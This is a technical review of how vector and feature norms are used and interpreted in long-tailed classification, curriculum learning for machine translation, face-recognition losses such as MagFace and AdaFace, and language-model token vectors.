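Changing the classifier cannot fix poor features. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) reports that when researchers retrain all the parameters of a large pretrained network on long-tailed data, the training photographs of each class end up close together, but new photographs of rare classes remain scattered. Adjusting the scores by class share relies on new photographs of a class resembling its training photographs, and here they do not. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) similarly notes that corrections that multiply the scores can reduce the effect of this mismatch but not remove it.

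### Is the norm still to blame?

*Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) still attributes a classifier's bias towards common classes to the larger norms of those classes' vectors, but Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* that comparing norms across classes is meaningless.

One objection to τ-normalisation is that adding the same vector to every class vector changes the norms but not the predictions. Suppose a common class has the vector (2, 0) and a rare class has (0, 1). Adding (0, 2) to both gives (2, 2) and (0, 3), so the rare class now has the longer vector. For the feature (1, 1), the scores change from 2 and 1 to 4 and 3. The gap is the same, so the softmax probabilities are too. But τ-normalisation with τ = 1 would put the boundary in a different place for the new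 pair, so two classifiers that make the same predictions can make different ones after normalisation. The objection is weaker in practice, because weight decay favours the shortest of these equivalent sets of vectors.

Sun and colleagues propose measuring the gap between the average score of the right class and the average score of the wrong ones, and report that methods do better when this gap is similar for all classes. Adjusting norms can still help, even when they are a poor measure of what went wrong. In the same paper's comparison of 11 existing methods on the same CIFAR-100 features, τ-normalisation raised overall accuracy from 48.44% to 53.01%, the second-best result, and accuracy on the rarest classes from 14.33% to 34.30%.

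Zhang, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation*, go beyond equal norms and give rare classes the longest vectors. Their method learns a length for each class, with the constraint that lengths never decrease from the most common class to the rarest. Researchers disagree about whether networks learn too little about rare classes (underfitting) or memorise their few examples (overfitting), and the paper defends its method by arguing for underfitting. It shows that a short class vector implies that the network models the class's features as widely spread, which it interprets as underfitting.

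Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, and photographs of trucks, a rare class, clustered tightly in training but scattered in testing. This evidence is less clear than their conclusion, because overfitting produces the same pattern. They reply that the training clusters do not reflect real learning, because the common classes merely squeeze the trucks into the space left over.

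Adding their method to a strong existing system raised its overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 56.3% to 57.7%, the best in their comparison. Accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 photographs was 31.1%, barely above the 30.7% that Kang and colleagues had reached with τ-normalisation in 2019. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022) combined stronger weight decay with a cap on the norms and reached 41.5% on those classes, but only 53.9% overall.

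## Norm-based curriculum learning for translation, 2020

Nguyen and Chiang, like Kang and colleagues, treated unequal norms as a fault to correct. In the same years, Liu, Lai and colleagues at the University of Macau used norms to order training sentences. Their *Norm-Based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) estimated how hard each sentence was from the norms of its words and gave the translation model the easy sentences first. The model learned faster and translated better, but it is hard to tell how much the norms contributed, because this measure of difficulty also rises with sentence length.

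### Easy sentences first

Curriculum learning trains a network on easy examples before hard ones. Liu and colleagues built on a method that Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. The method gives each sentence a difficulty between 0 and 1 based on its rank in the training set, so a sentence at 0.3 is harder than 30% of the others. It also gives the model a competence between 0 and 1, which rises during training. Each update uses sentences drawn at random from those whose difficulty is below the model's competence.

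Platanios and colleagues tried ranking the sentences in two ways, by number of words and by rarity. Rarity is the sum of −log p over the words of the sentence, where p is a word's share of the text. A word that makes up one hundredth of the text adds 4.6 to the sum, and one that makes up a hundred-thousandth adds 11.5.

Competence starts at c₀ = 0.01, so the model first sees only the easiest 1% of sentences. If competence then rose in a straight line, the new sentences would join an ever larger pool, and the model would see each of them less often. Platanios and colleagues therefore made the growth rate inversely proportional to the current competence, dc/dt = P/c, where P is a constant. The solution that reaches 1 after T updates is

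c(t) = min( 1, √( t × (1 − c₀²) / T + c₀² ) )

A quarter of the way through the curriculum, the model can already use about half of the sentences. The curriculum's length, T, is the number of updates that a model trained without a curriculum needs to reach about 90% of its final BLEU score, so every new translation system first needs an ordinary training run.

### Three uses of the norm

Liu and colleagues replaced the rarity score with a sum of norms:

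d(x) = ‖x₁‖ + ‖x₂‖ + ... + ‖x_I‖

Here x₁ to x_I are the vectors of the words in the source sentence. They come from fastText, a relative of word2vec, which Liu and colleagues trained separately on the source-language text. In these vectors, rare words and words with a narrow use have high norms. In the output vectors of a translation model, such words mostly have low norms, so a sum over those would rank many sentences full of rare words as easy.

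The second norm belongs to the translation model itself. Its input vectors for the source language form a table, and m_t is the norm of the whole table after t updates. In an ordinary Transformer, this norm and the BLEU score both rose quickly for about 30,000 updates and then levelled off, so Liu and colleagues used the norm's growth as a sign of competence:

c = min( 1, √( (m_t − m₀) × (1 − c₀²) / (λm × m₀) + c₀² ) )

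The constant λm, set to 2.5, determines how much the norm of the embedding table must grow before the curriculum ends. This makes T unnecessary, so the preliminary training run is no longer needed.

Finally, they multiplied each sentence's loss by a weight:

weight = (difficulty / competence)^λw

With λw = 0.5, the weight is a square root. It is close to 1 for sentences at the edge of what the model may see, and lower for easier ones. The table follows a sentence of difficulty 0.3 through training:

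| Norm of the table, relative to its start | Competence | Weight of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | not yet in use |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.55 |

The sentence enters training when the table's norm has grown by about 22%, and its weight then falls as the model improves. The weighting continues to favor hard sentences after the curriculum ends, when a sentence at difficulty 0.04 still counts only a fifth as much as the hardest one.

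### Results

Liu and colleagues tested the method on English–German, with 4.5 million sentence pairs, using Transformers of the same size throughout. The last column shows how many updates each system needed to match the best performance of the model without a curriculum.

| Training | BLEU, tuning data | BLEU, test data | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| no curriculum | 25.90 | 27.64 | 100,000 |
| rarity curriculum of Platanios and colleagues | 26.39 | 28.19 | 60,000 |
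| the same, with competence from the norm | 26.59 | 28.51 | 50,000 |
| the same, with difficulty from the norm | 26.61 | 28.61 | 50,000 |
| the same, with the sentence weight added | 26.63 | 28.32 | 52,500 |
| all three changes | 26.89 | 28.81 | 45,000 |

The full method gained 1.17 points, of which the existing rarity curriculum accounts for 0.55 and the three uses of the norm for the other 0.62. Added one at a time, they gained 0.32, 0.42 and 0.13. These gains are small enough for chance to matter. In *Self-Paced Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran each of their English–German systems five times, and the scores of identical systems varied with a standard deviation of about 0.24. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.34. The full gain of 1.17 is much larger than chance would likely produce,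 but the gains from the separate parts are not.

The settings had little effect. BLEU on the tuning data stayed between 26.62 and 26.89 for λm from 1 to 4, and was 26.71 without the sentence weight.

For Chinese–English, with about 20 million sentence pairs, Liu and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned on English–German. BLEU rose from 23.69 without a curriculum to 24.30 with the rarity curriculum and 25.25 with the norm-based one. The norm-based system took 45,000 updates to match the ordinary system, which took 150,000. They didn't test the three parts separately on this language pair.

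Liu and colleagues also divided the English–German test sentences into three equal groups by difficulty. The rarity curriculum did much better than ordinary training on the easy group but worse on the middle one. They attribute this to the model continuing to see easy sentences after it has learned them. Adding the sentence weight to the rarity curriculum removed most of this imbalance, and the full method beat ordinary training on all three groups.

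### Length or norm?

A sum of norms grows with every word, so a long sentence of common words can score higher than a short one of rare words. Ten words of norm 2 add up to 20, while four words of norm 4 add up to 16. Sentences in the training set have up to 200 tokens, whereas the norms of individual words differ much less. In Schakel and Wilson's physics abstracts, the vector for "june" was four times as long as the one for "the". Average norms vary even less between sentences, so the ranking must follow length closely. The four sentences that Liu and colleagues print from their first training batches, such as "It was not.", have three to five tokens, while the four from ordinary training have 16 to 38.

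The ablations can't separate the two influences. The one that replaces rarity with the norm compares two sums over words, and both grow with sentence length. The 0.42-point gain is therefore some evidence, limited by the use of single runs, that norms rank sentences better than frequencies do, but it doesn't show how either compares with simply counting words. Two more runs would have answered the question, one using sentence length as the difficulty and one using the average norm per word, which leaves length out.

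Results from other groups suggest that sentence length accounts for much of the gain from ranking sentences by difficulty. Platanios and colleagues report that earlier attempts with the average, minimum or maximum word frequency of a sentence had not worked well, so they used a sum. With the square-root formula and a Transformer, their rarity ranking beat their length ranking by 0.24 points on English–Vietnamese, 0.36 on French–English and 0.88 on English–German. Wan and colleagues found no such advantage on English–German, with 28.02 for rarity and 27.99 for length.

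*Token-wise Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) accidentally provides similar evidence. It reran the norm-based method with word norms from a trained Transformer instead of fastText. Its English–German models used one table for all input and output vectors, and rare tokens tend to have short vectors in such a table, as Raunak and colleagues found in a similar model. If that was true here, the norms marked rare words as easy, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues intended. The curriculum still gained 0.41 points, which would be surprising if the ranking depended mostly on the norms.

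### Rare words with low norms

*Norm-Based Curriculum Learning* is inconsistent about which words have small norms. In its introduction and its review of earlier research, most frequent words and "context-insensitive rare words" have small norms. In the section on sentence difficulty, context-insensitive words instead have higher norms, with the explanation that a word usually found in specific contexts is significant.

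The two statements may use "context-insensitive" in different senses. A word that appears in any context, like Wilson and Schakel's VOID, gets a short vector, and a word that appears only in the same few contexts gets a long one. Both statements would then be correct, but the paper would be using one term for opposite cases.

Liu and colleagues also summarise Schakel and Wilson's result by saying that norms rise as frequency falls, which leaves out the rarest words, whose vectors are short. With the norms from the physics abstracts, a sentence containing "october" would count as easier than the same sentence with the more common "june", whereas the rarity score always treats the rarer word as harder. Liu and colleagues' training text had 107 million English words, and the translation system split rare words into subword units, so the effect on their ranking was probably small. The effect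 would matter more for a language with little text.

### What other groups found

Four groups have tested these curricula on English–German with a Transformer. They used different test data and preparation, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

| Group | No curriculum | Rarity curriculum | Norm-based curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platanios and colleagues | 27.95 | 30.16 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 27.64 | 28.19 | 28.81 |
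| Wan and colleagues | 27.90 | 28.02 | – |
| Liang and colleagues | 28.10 | 28.27 | 28.51 |

The gain from the rarity curriculum fell from 2.2 points to between 0.1 and 0.6 when other groups tried it. Wan and colleagues suspect that batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, is the reason. Platanios and colleagues used batches of 5,120 tokens, while Wan and colleagues used 32,768. Large batches already make early training steadier, which leaves less for a curriculum to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, since Liu and colleagues also used about 32,000 tokens and still gained 0.55.

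The norm-based method did worst where training text was scarce. Liang and colleagues tried it on four small collections of 133,000 to 612,000 sentence pairs. It lowered BLEU by 0.38 on English–Vietnamese and 0.09 on German–English, and raised it by 0.07 on French–English and 0.15 on Romanian–English. At a competence of 0.01, the model learns from only about 1,300 English–Vietnamese sentence pairs, and they attribute the poor results to the lack of variety in so small a sample. Their own method, which shows the model the beginning of every target sentence and gradually extends it, gained 0.4 to 1.1 BLEU points on the same collections.

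Liu and colleagues describe λm as independent of the task, but Liang and colleagues had to lower it from 2.5 to 0.25 on the small collections. The curriculum then ends when the embedding table's norm has grown by 25% instead of 250%. The formula measures growth relative to the table's random starting values, so a model whose vectors start twice as long must lengthen them by twice as much to count as equally competent. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) estimates competence more directly, from the model's performance on held-out sentences.

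Another problem with any fixed ranking is that difficulty can change as the model learns. Wan and colleagues measured a model's confidence by translating each training sentence five times with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much the probabilities varied. They then weighted the loss by this confidence. Early in training, confidence was higher on short sentences, so the weighting favoured them as a curriculum would, but later confidence was lowest on sentences of medium length. The method scored 28.87 on English–German, about a point above ordinary training.

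### Norms and curricula since 2020

Researchers have also used norms in translation to detect training pairs where the "translation" doesn't match the source. Koehn (2020) and a colleague at Johns Hopkins University included the norm of embeddings among several signals for filtering Pashto–English and Khmer–English text. *Norm-based Noisy Corpora Filtering and Refurbishing in Neural Machine Translation* (Lu and Zhang, 2022) used the norms of features instead of stored vectors. At each word, a Transformer decoder computes one vector from the source sentence and another from the translation so far. If the two sentences don't match, the source is little help, so the model has to rely on the translation so far.

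Lu and Zhang score each word by dividing the norm of the source vector by the norm of the other vector, after correcting the second norm for its growth along the sentence. Sentence pairs with a low average score stop contributing to the loss. On five web-crawled collections, this raised BLEU by 0.14 to 0.62 points over filtering by simple rules. On the Pashto–English task, it matched the best competition entry at one of the two data sizes, without the clean parallel text that the entry needed. The score depends on the model, so they set the cut-off for each collection using 200 hand-labelled pairs.

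Researchers have continued to work on curriculum learning, mostly without using norms. In *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026) catalogued 107 strategies from 90 conference papers on language processing. Only one, the method of Liu and colleagues, ranks examples by word-vector norms. Toborek and colleagues conclude that researchers have not agreed on a measure of difficulty, partly because papers change the ranking and the schedule together.

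Frequency has lasted better as a measure, though other measures sometimes work better. In *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025), a small language model that trained first on Simple English Wikipedia and then on ordinary Wikipedia reached a lower perplexity than models whose curricula used sentence length, word rarity or a readability formula. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) orders the training text of larger models by indices that include word frequency. The frequency index had an average correlation of 0.73 with the loss of trained models. Length can't explain this correlation, because every sample was 2,048 tokens long.

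## Face recognition, 2020–2026: the feature norm as a measure of image quality

Fixing every feature at the same length, or norm, made face recognition more accurate, but it also discarded a rough measure of how clear each photograph was. Around 2020, researchers began to put the norm back into the training loss. Their systems still compare faces by direction alone, but the norm affects how strict the loss is for each photograph.

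### Digits, faces and lung nodules

Parde and colleagues and Ranjan and colleagues had linked short features to poor photographs of faces. A group at the Beijing Institute of Technology tested whether the link holds for other images. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Contraction Mapping of Feature Norms for Classifier Learning*, trained three different networks with the ordinary softmax loss, one on handwritten digits, one on faces and one on lung nodules in CT scans. They ranked the images by feature norm and compared the lowest 20% with the rest. Observers found the low-norm images generally worse in all three cases, and the networks made more mistakes on them:

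| Images | Average norm, lowest 20% | Average norm, other 80% | Errors, lowest 20% | Errors, other 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 65.4 | 189.2 | 0.68% | 0.35% |
| faces | 13.7 | 25.5 | 1.68% | 0.39% |
| lung nodules | 3.4 | 8.0 | 15.14% | 3.29% |

The nodule test set was small, with 36 errors among 237 low-norm images and 31 among the other 946, but the gap is too large to be chance. The error rates don't show that poor quality was the cause, because a network can also lower its loss by giving a short feature to a sharp image that is hard to classify. The only evidence about quality comes from people looking at the two groups of images, and Liu and colleagues also chose the 20% cut-off by eye.

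Their remedy squeezes the norms into a narrow range without changing their order. Before computing the loss, the network replaces each norm with

new norm = L + (2σ(norm) − 1) × (U − L)

where σ is the sigmoid function, L is the lower bound that Ranjan and colleagues derived for α, and U is three times L. The aim is to give poor images more influence on training than good ones, while keeping the gap between their norms small.

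With ten classes, L is 4.3 and U is 12.8. A feature of norm 1 gets a new norm of 8.2 and a feature of norm 3 gets 12.0, but every norm above 6 becomes almost exactly 12.8. Unless the new loss makes features much shorter than those in the table, the method is close to fixing the norm. It still beat NormFace on IJB-B, a face benchmark with many video frames, where accuracy rose from 89.8% to 93.2% on the low-norm group and from 98.9% to 99.2% on the rest. Some of that gain may come from a different scale, since NormFace used 32 in that test and the formula gives a U of about 41 for 87,000 people.

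### Additive and angular margins

The methods that came next use the norm to set a margin. With a plain cosine loss, the network has done its job once a photograph's feature is closer in direction to the right person's class vector than to anyone else's. A margin lowers the right person's score during training, so that the network has to bring the feature closer still. If θ is the angle between the feature and the right person's class vector, the two most common versions are

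additive margin (*CosFace*): score = s × (cos θ − m)

angular margin (*ArcFace*): score = s × cos(θ + m)

The scale s is usually 64. The margin m is typically 0.35 in *CosFace* and 0.5 in *ArcFace*, where it is an angle in radians (about 29°). The margin does not change the scores of the wrong people.

Suppose a feature is 50° from the right person's vector and 65° from the nearest wrong one. The cosines are 0.64 and 0.42, so the network already identifies the person correctly. The additive margin lowers 0.64 to 0.29, and the angular margin lowers it to 0.20. Both are below 0.42, so training continues to pull the feature towards the right vector. If the angle to the wrong vector stays at 65°, the pull weakens only once the feature is within about 39° of the right vector with the additive margin, or 36° with the angular one.

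### MagFace: longer features get larger margins

A fixed margin is the same for a passport photograph and a blurred video frame. *MagFace* makes the angular margin grow with the feature's norm before rescaling, written here as a:

m(a) = 0.40 + 0.40 × (a − 10) / 100

The formula covers norms from 10 to 110, so margins run from 0.40 to 0.80. By itself, this rule would make all features short, because a shorter feature has a smaller margin and so a lower loss. MagFace therefore adds a second term to the loss, 35 × g(a), where

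g(a) = 1/a + a/110²

This term falls as the norm rises towards 110, so it rewards long features.

The norm settles where the two effects balance. Let p be the probability that the network gives the right person, with the margin included. Lengthening the feature by one unit raises the margin by 0.004, which raises the softmax part of the loss by the amount on the left below. It lowers the second term by the amount on the right:

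(1 − p) × 64 × sin(θ + m(a)) × 0.004 = 35 × (1/a² − 1/110²)

If the network can't identify the person in a photograph, 1 − p is close to 1 and the norm settles at a low value. The norm settles at about 12 when (1 − p) × sin(θ + m(a)) is 0.9, at about 28 when this product is 0.16, and at about 35 when it is 0.10. The last two values are close to the norms that *MagFace* reports for profile faces (28) and frontal faces (35). *MagFace* also proves the general rule that the norm rises as the person becomes easier to recognise.

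MagFace's loss directly rewards a link between feature norm and image quality, which is only a by-product of training with the ordinary softmax loss. Quality here means recognisability, and a sharp photograph can still be hard to recognise. A new photograph has no class vector to compare it with, so its norm is useful only if the network has learned to give short features to pictures that resemble the hard ones in the training set.

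### AdaFace: stressing hard photographs only when they are clear

Kim, Jain and Liu (2022), in *AdaFace*, argue that MagFace gives too little weight to hard photographs, which a network needs in order to learn fine distinctions. But they think a loss should stress hard photographs only when the picture is clear. A network can learn from a sharp photograph that is hard because of an unusual pose, but if the photograph is too blurred to show who it is, the network can only guess or use irrelevant clues such as the colour of the clothes.

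Their loss needs a quality score for every training image, and they use the feature's norm. Since the size of a norm depends on the network, they first standardise it:

ẑ = 0.33 × (norm − average norm) / standard deviation

The average and standard deviation are running values over recent training batches. ẑ is limited to the range −1 to 1, which affects only norms about three or more standard deviations from the average. Training treats ẑ as a constant, so the network can't lower its loss by shortening features to get an easier margin, as it could in MagFace without the second term.

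AdaFace then combines both kinds of margin, with m = 0.4:

score = 64 × (cos(θ − mẑ) − (m + mẑ))

When ẑ is −1, the additive part is zero and the formula matches *ArcFace*. When ẑ is 0, it matches *CosFace*. When ẑ is 1, the angular part becomes a margin of −0.4 and the additive part doubles to 0.8.

The reason for this design lies in the gradient. The strength of the correction that an image sends through its score for the right person is

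(1 − p) × 64 × sin(θ − mẑ) / sin θ

The last factor depends on the margin. For an additive margin it is always 1, so all badly misclassified images count equally. For an angular margin it shrinks as θ grows, so the hardest images count less. A negative angular margin has the opposite effect.

For example, suppose the average norm is 20 and the standard deviation is 5. A poor photograph has a norm of 10 and a clear one has a norm of 30. The table works out the formulas for both, once with the feature 60° from the right person's class vector and once with it 80° away:

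| | Poor photograph | Clear photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 10 | 30 |
| ẑ | −0.66 | 0.66 |
| Change to the angle | +15° | −15° |
| Amount subtracted from the cosine | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Score at 60° | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Score at 80° | −14.4 | −15.3 |
| Multiplier at 60° | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Multiplier at 80° | 1.01 | 0.92 |

If the nearest wrong person has a cosine of 0.2, that person scores 12.8, more than the correct person in all four cases, so 1 − p is always close to 1. Increasing the angle from 60° to 80° makes both photographs harder, but it lowers the poor photograph's multiplier by 9% and raises the clear one's by 13%, as Kim and colleagues intended.

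However, the rule changes the emphasis only among photographs of similar norm. The poor photograph has a larger multiplier than the clear one at both angles. The clear photograph still has to meet a stricter requirement, because its margin is larger overall. With the wrong person's cosine still at 0.2, the clear photograph has to come within about 45° of its class vector before the right person scores higher, while the poor one only has to come within about 55°.

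### How well the norm tracks BRISQUE

To check that the norm reflects image quality, Kim and colleagues compared it with BRISQUE, a widely used program that rates an image from its pixel statistics, without a perfect copy for comparison. Because a high BRISQUE score means a bad image, they used 1 − BRISQUE. At the end of training, the correlation between this score and the norm was 0.52 for 1,534 randomly chosen training images, so the norm accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the score (0.52² ≈ 0.27).

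Even this figure may be too high, because the sample included images that the training program had deliberately damaged by cropping them, changing their colour and brightness, or shrinking and re-enlarging them. Each change had a 20% chance of happening, so about half of the images had at least one. This probably made the range of quality wider than in an ordinary collection, which tends to raise a correlation.

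The correlation was similar in a network trained with the *ArcFace* loss, which doesn't depend on the norm. Ranjan and colleagues' explanation, that the softmax loss lengthens the features of easy images, therefore can't account for the correlation in that network.

Kim and colleagues also tried setting the margins with other quality scores, using a small network and a sixth of the training images. They averaged the results over five benchmarks of clear photographs and over three tests on IJB-S, a collection of surveillance video. For comparison, they used CurricularFace, a loss that puts more weight on hard photographs as training goes on.

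| What sets the margins | Clear photographs | Surveillance video |
|---|---|---|
| feature norm | 93.74 | 35.40 |
| probability of the right person | 93.46 | 35.17 |
| BRISQUE | 93.43 | 34.55 |
| CurricularFace | 93.43 | 32.92 |

Most of the gain on surveillance video came from the adaptive margins, whichever score set them. The norm beat the probability by only 0.23 points. BRISQUE was at a disadvantage because Kim and colleagues computed its scores before the training program degraded the images.

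### AdaFace on poor photographs

The full-size AdaFace network did about as well as competing networks on clear photographs and better on poor ones. All the networks in the table are the same size and were trained on the same 5.8 million images. The IJB-C column gives the percentage of same-person pairs accepted when one in 10,000 pairs of different people is wrongly accepted. The last two columns give the percentage of searches that ranked the right person first. One covers surveillance video matched against single good photographs, and the other covers TinyFace, a set of very small pictures.

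| Loss | Five clear benchmarks | IJB-C | Surveillance video | TinyFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 96.78 | 96.03 | 57.35 | – |
| MagFace | 97.10 | 95.97 | – | – |
| CurricularFace | 97.16 | 96.10 | 62.43 | 63.68 |
| AdaFace | 97.19 | 96.89 | 65.26 | 68.21 |

On IJB-C, MagFace did no better than ArcFace, and AdaFace missed 23% fewer pairs than MagFace. So training with a loss that builds quality into the norm doesn't necessarily improve face recognition.

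AdaFace's advantage over CurricularFace depended on the training images. In a test with a mid-sized network trained without artificially damaged images, the two methods scored about the same on surveillance video, at 40.95 for AdaFace and 41.00 for CurricularFace. When each kind of damage was applied with a 20% chance, AdaFace rose to 41.82 and CurricularFace fell to 40.84. This supports the argument that AdaFace can ignore images too degraded to recognize, but it also means that the method helps mainly when training includes many of them.

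Better training data made a larger difference than the choice of loss. ArcFace trained on WebFace4M, a newer collection of 4.2 million images, reached 71.11% on TinyFace, higher than AdaFace reached with the older images. AdaFace trained on WebFace4M reached 72.02%.

### Image quality and biometric utility

A sharp face photograph can still be of little use for recognition, for example because it shows the person from the side. *CR-FIQA* (Boutros, Fang and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes perceived quality, which programs like BRISQUE estimate, from utility, the image's value to a recognition system.

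Researchers use an error-versus-discard curve, called an error-versus-reject curve in earlier papers, to measure how well a score predicts utility. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms*, describe the usual procedure. A recognition system compares many pairs of photographs of the same person at a fixed threshold, and some pairs fail to match. Each pair gets the lower of its two photographs' quality scores. Researchers then discard the pairs with the lowest scores, a few at a time, and recompute the failure rate on the remaining pairs.

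Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs fail, a rate of 5%, and we discard the 20 pairs with the lowest scores. If all 20 were failures, 30 of the remaining 980 pairs fail, or 3.1%. If the scores were random, we would expect to remove one failure, leaving 49 of 980, which is still 5%. If none of the 20 was a failure, the rate rises slightly to 5.1%. The curve therefore falls steeply for a good score, stays flat for a useless one, and rises if the discarded pairs are ones the system matches better than average. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, and smaller is better.

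Boutros and colleagues built their own score on the certainty ratio. For a training photograph,

certainty ratio = cosine with the right person / (1 + cosine with the nearest wrong person)

If a photograph has a cosine of 0.7 with the right person's class vector and 0.2 with the nearest wrong person's, its ratio is 0.7 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.58. If the nearest wrong person were a lookalike with a cosine of 0.4, the ratio would fall to 0.50. The ratio can't be computed for a new photograph, because the person in it has no class vector, so the network has an extra output that learns to predict the ratio during training.

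They compared this prediction, called CR-FIQA, with BRISQUE and with the norm from a MagFace network. A separate CurricularFace network did the recognising, with its threshold set to let through one in 1,000 pairs of different people. The table gives areas under the curve for five of the eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | BRISQUE | MagFace norm | CR-FIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (mostly clear photographs) | 0.0041 | 0.0016 | 0.0023 |
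| CFP-FP (frontal against profile) | 0.0323 | 0.0078 | 0.0054 |
| CPLFW (varied poses) | 0.2709 | 0.0449 | 0.0324 |
| IJB-C (photographs and video frames) | 0.0362 | 0.0163 | 0.0134 |
| XQLFW (very good against very bad) | 0.6146 | 0.3758 | 0.1716 |

MagFace's norm predicted which pairs would fail much better than BRISQUE did on all five benchmarks. It also beat CR-FIQA on LFW, but CR-FIQA did better on the other four, by the widest margin on XQLFW. BRISQUE was the worst of the three on XQLFW, even though that benchmark's images were chosen partly by their BRISQUE scores.

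This weakens the evidence for AdaFace's choice of score. A correlation with BRISQUE suggests that the norm follows visible clarity, which is a poor guide to utility. *MagFace* had also reported poor discard curves for BRISQUE a year before *AdaFace* used it as the reference measure of quality.

### FunFace: norm and utility part ways

*FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) plotted the norms that an AdaFace network gave the XQLFW images against three modern utility scores, including CR-FIQA. In all three plots, the norm rose with utility among low-utility images but tended to fall as utility rose further. Images with large norms varied widely in utility.

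They also plotted discard curves for AdaFace on XQLFW. Discarding the images that CR-FIQA rated lowest in quality gradually lowered the share of same-person pairs that failed to match, while discarding those that BRISQUE rated lowest raised it.

The reversal is a pattern seen in density plots, without correlation figures, and it comes from one collection whose images were chosen to be extreme. The utility scores are estimates, but the three scores work in different ways and agree, so a flaw in one of them is unlikely to explain the pattern.

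FunFace keeps AdaFace's two margins but replaces ẑ with a mixture:

κ = λ × ẑ + (1 − λ) × (standardised certainty ratio)

Babnik and colleagues use a slightly different ratio, the cosine with the right person divided by the cosine with the nearest wrong one, and standardise it in the same way as the norm. Their main results match the setting λ = 0.1, which gives the norm a weight of 0.1 in the mixture. If the clear photograph from the earlier example, with ẑ = 0.66, resembles someone else and so has a standardised ratio of −0.5, then κ is −0.38, and FunFace treats it much as AdaFace would treat a rather poor photograph.

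Kim and colleagues chose the norm because it differs from difficulty, which let them distinguish a clear photograph that is hard to recognize from one too poor to recognize. The certainty ratio, by contrast, depends only on angles, so it largely measures difficulty.

FunFace matched AdaFace on clear photographs and beat it on poor ones. When trained on WebFace4M, it ranked the right person first in 73.31% of TinyFace searches, compared with 72.02% for the published AdaFace. But FunFace was also trained with more kinds of artificial damage, including noise and masked areas. When Babnik and colleagues trained AdaFace with the same damage, it reached 72.99%. The certainty ratio therefore added only about 0.3 points, or roughly 12 of 3,728 searches. AdaFace did better than FunFace with λ set to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

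The gains on drone and surveillance footage were larger. With the older training images, the share of drone frames identified correctly rose from 59.0% to 65.2% in one scenario and from 27.5% to 32.7% in another. These comparisons used the released AdaFace models, which were trained without the extra kinds of damage, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the added damage and how much from the ratio. Computing the loss took about 16 times as long as for AdaFace, because the program has to find the nearest wrong person for every image.

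### Which photographs the norm can judge

The norm responds to some defects and not others. Yu and Wei (2024) varied one defect at a time in *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition* and measured the norm of a feature computed from the whole face. As heads turned from 0° to 90°, the norm fell almost in a straight line, and its correlation with the angle was −0.44 for turns of up to 45°. Artificial motion blur also lowered the norm (correlation −0.58), but expressions such as anger and disgust had almost no effect (0.03). This insensitivity to expression may be appropriate, because Yu and Wei argue that features of the whole face stay reliable when only parts of it are distorted.

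Despite the reversal in *FunFace*, Schlett and colleagues found that MagFace's norm is useful for ranking good photographs. They tested five quality scores with an ArcFace network, set the threshold so that 5% of same-person pairs failed before any were discarded, and then discarded up to 20% of pairs. They measured the area under the curve of failure rate against the share of pairs discarded, minus the area that even a perfect score would leave. Lower is better, and random scores would get about 0.0088. On LFW, MagFace's norm came first with 0.0036, just ahead of CR-FIQA with 0.0038. On TinyFace, where faces are about 30 pixels wide, CR-FIQA came first with 0.0059.

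The LFW result is fairly reliable because it is based on about 12,000 failures, 5% of the 242,257 pairs. Boutros and colleagues had instead set the threshold by the false match rate. Recognition on LFW is nearly perfect at that threshold, and they warned that having so few failures made the comparison there less meaningful.

The two findings are compatible if the training loss affects what the norm measures. MagFace's loss ties the norm to how easily the network recognises a person, whereas AdaFace's loss uses the norm without constraining it. No study compares the two norms on the same photographs, so this explanation is untested.

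Studies from different research groups, using different losses, agree that a very short feature is a good sign that a face is too blurred, too small or turned too far for the photograph to be useful. Among clear photographs, a longer feature is a reason to prefer one over another only if the network was trained as MagFace was. If a system can run a second network, a score trained to predict recognition is usually the better choice.

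## Language models, 2018–2026: how token frequency shapes the norm of token vectors

The norm of a language model's token vector depends on everything that happened to the vector during training, unlike the norm of a face feature. Nguyen and Chiang found in 2017 that rare words tended to have short output vectors, but they couldn't tell why from their measurements. Researchers have since identified several causes, which affect input and output vectors differently. Some of these causes lengthen the vectors of rare tokens, and in some models common tokens may have shorter vectors than rare ones.

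### One rare token during training

Suppose "skiff" is a single token that occurs 10 times in a training text of 10 million tokens. Its input and output vectors start as small random numbers.

The output vector w changes at every position in the text. Let h be the feature the model has computed from the preceding text, and p the probability it gives "skiff" as the next token. One step of plain gradient descent on the softmax loss changes w by

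rate × (1 − p) × h, if the next token is "skiff"

−rate × p × h, if it is any other token

where the rate is a small constant. So w gets a few strong pulls and a great many weak pushes. If p is one in a million on average, the ten pulls have a total weight of about 10, and so do the ten million pushes. They don't cancel, because the pulls point towards the features of sentences about small boats and the pushes point away from the features of text in general.

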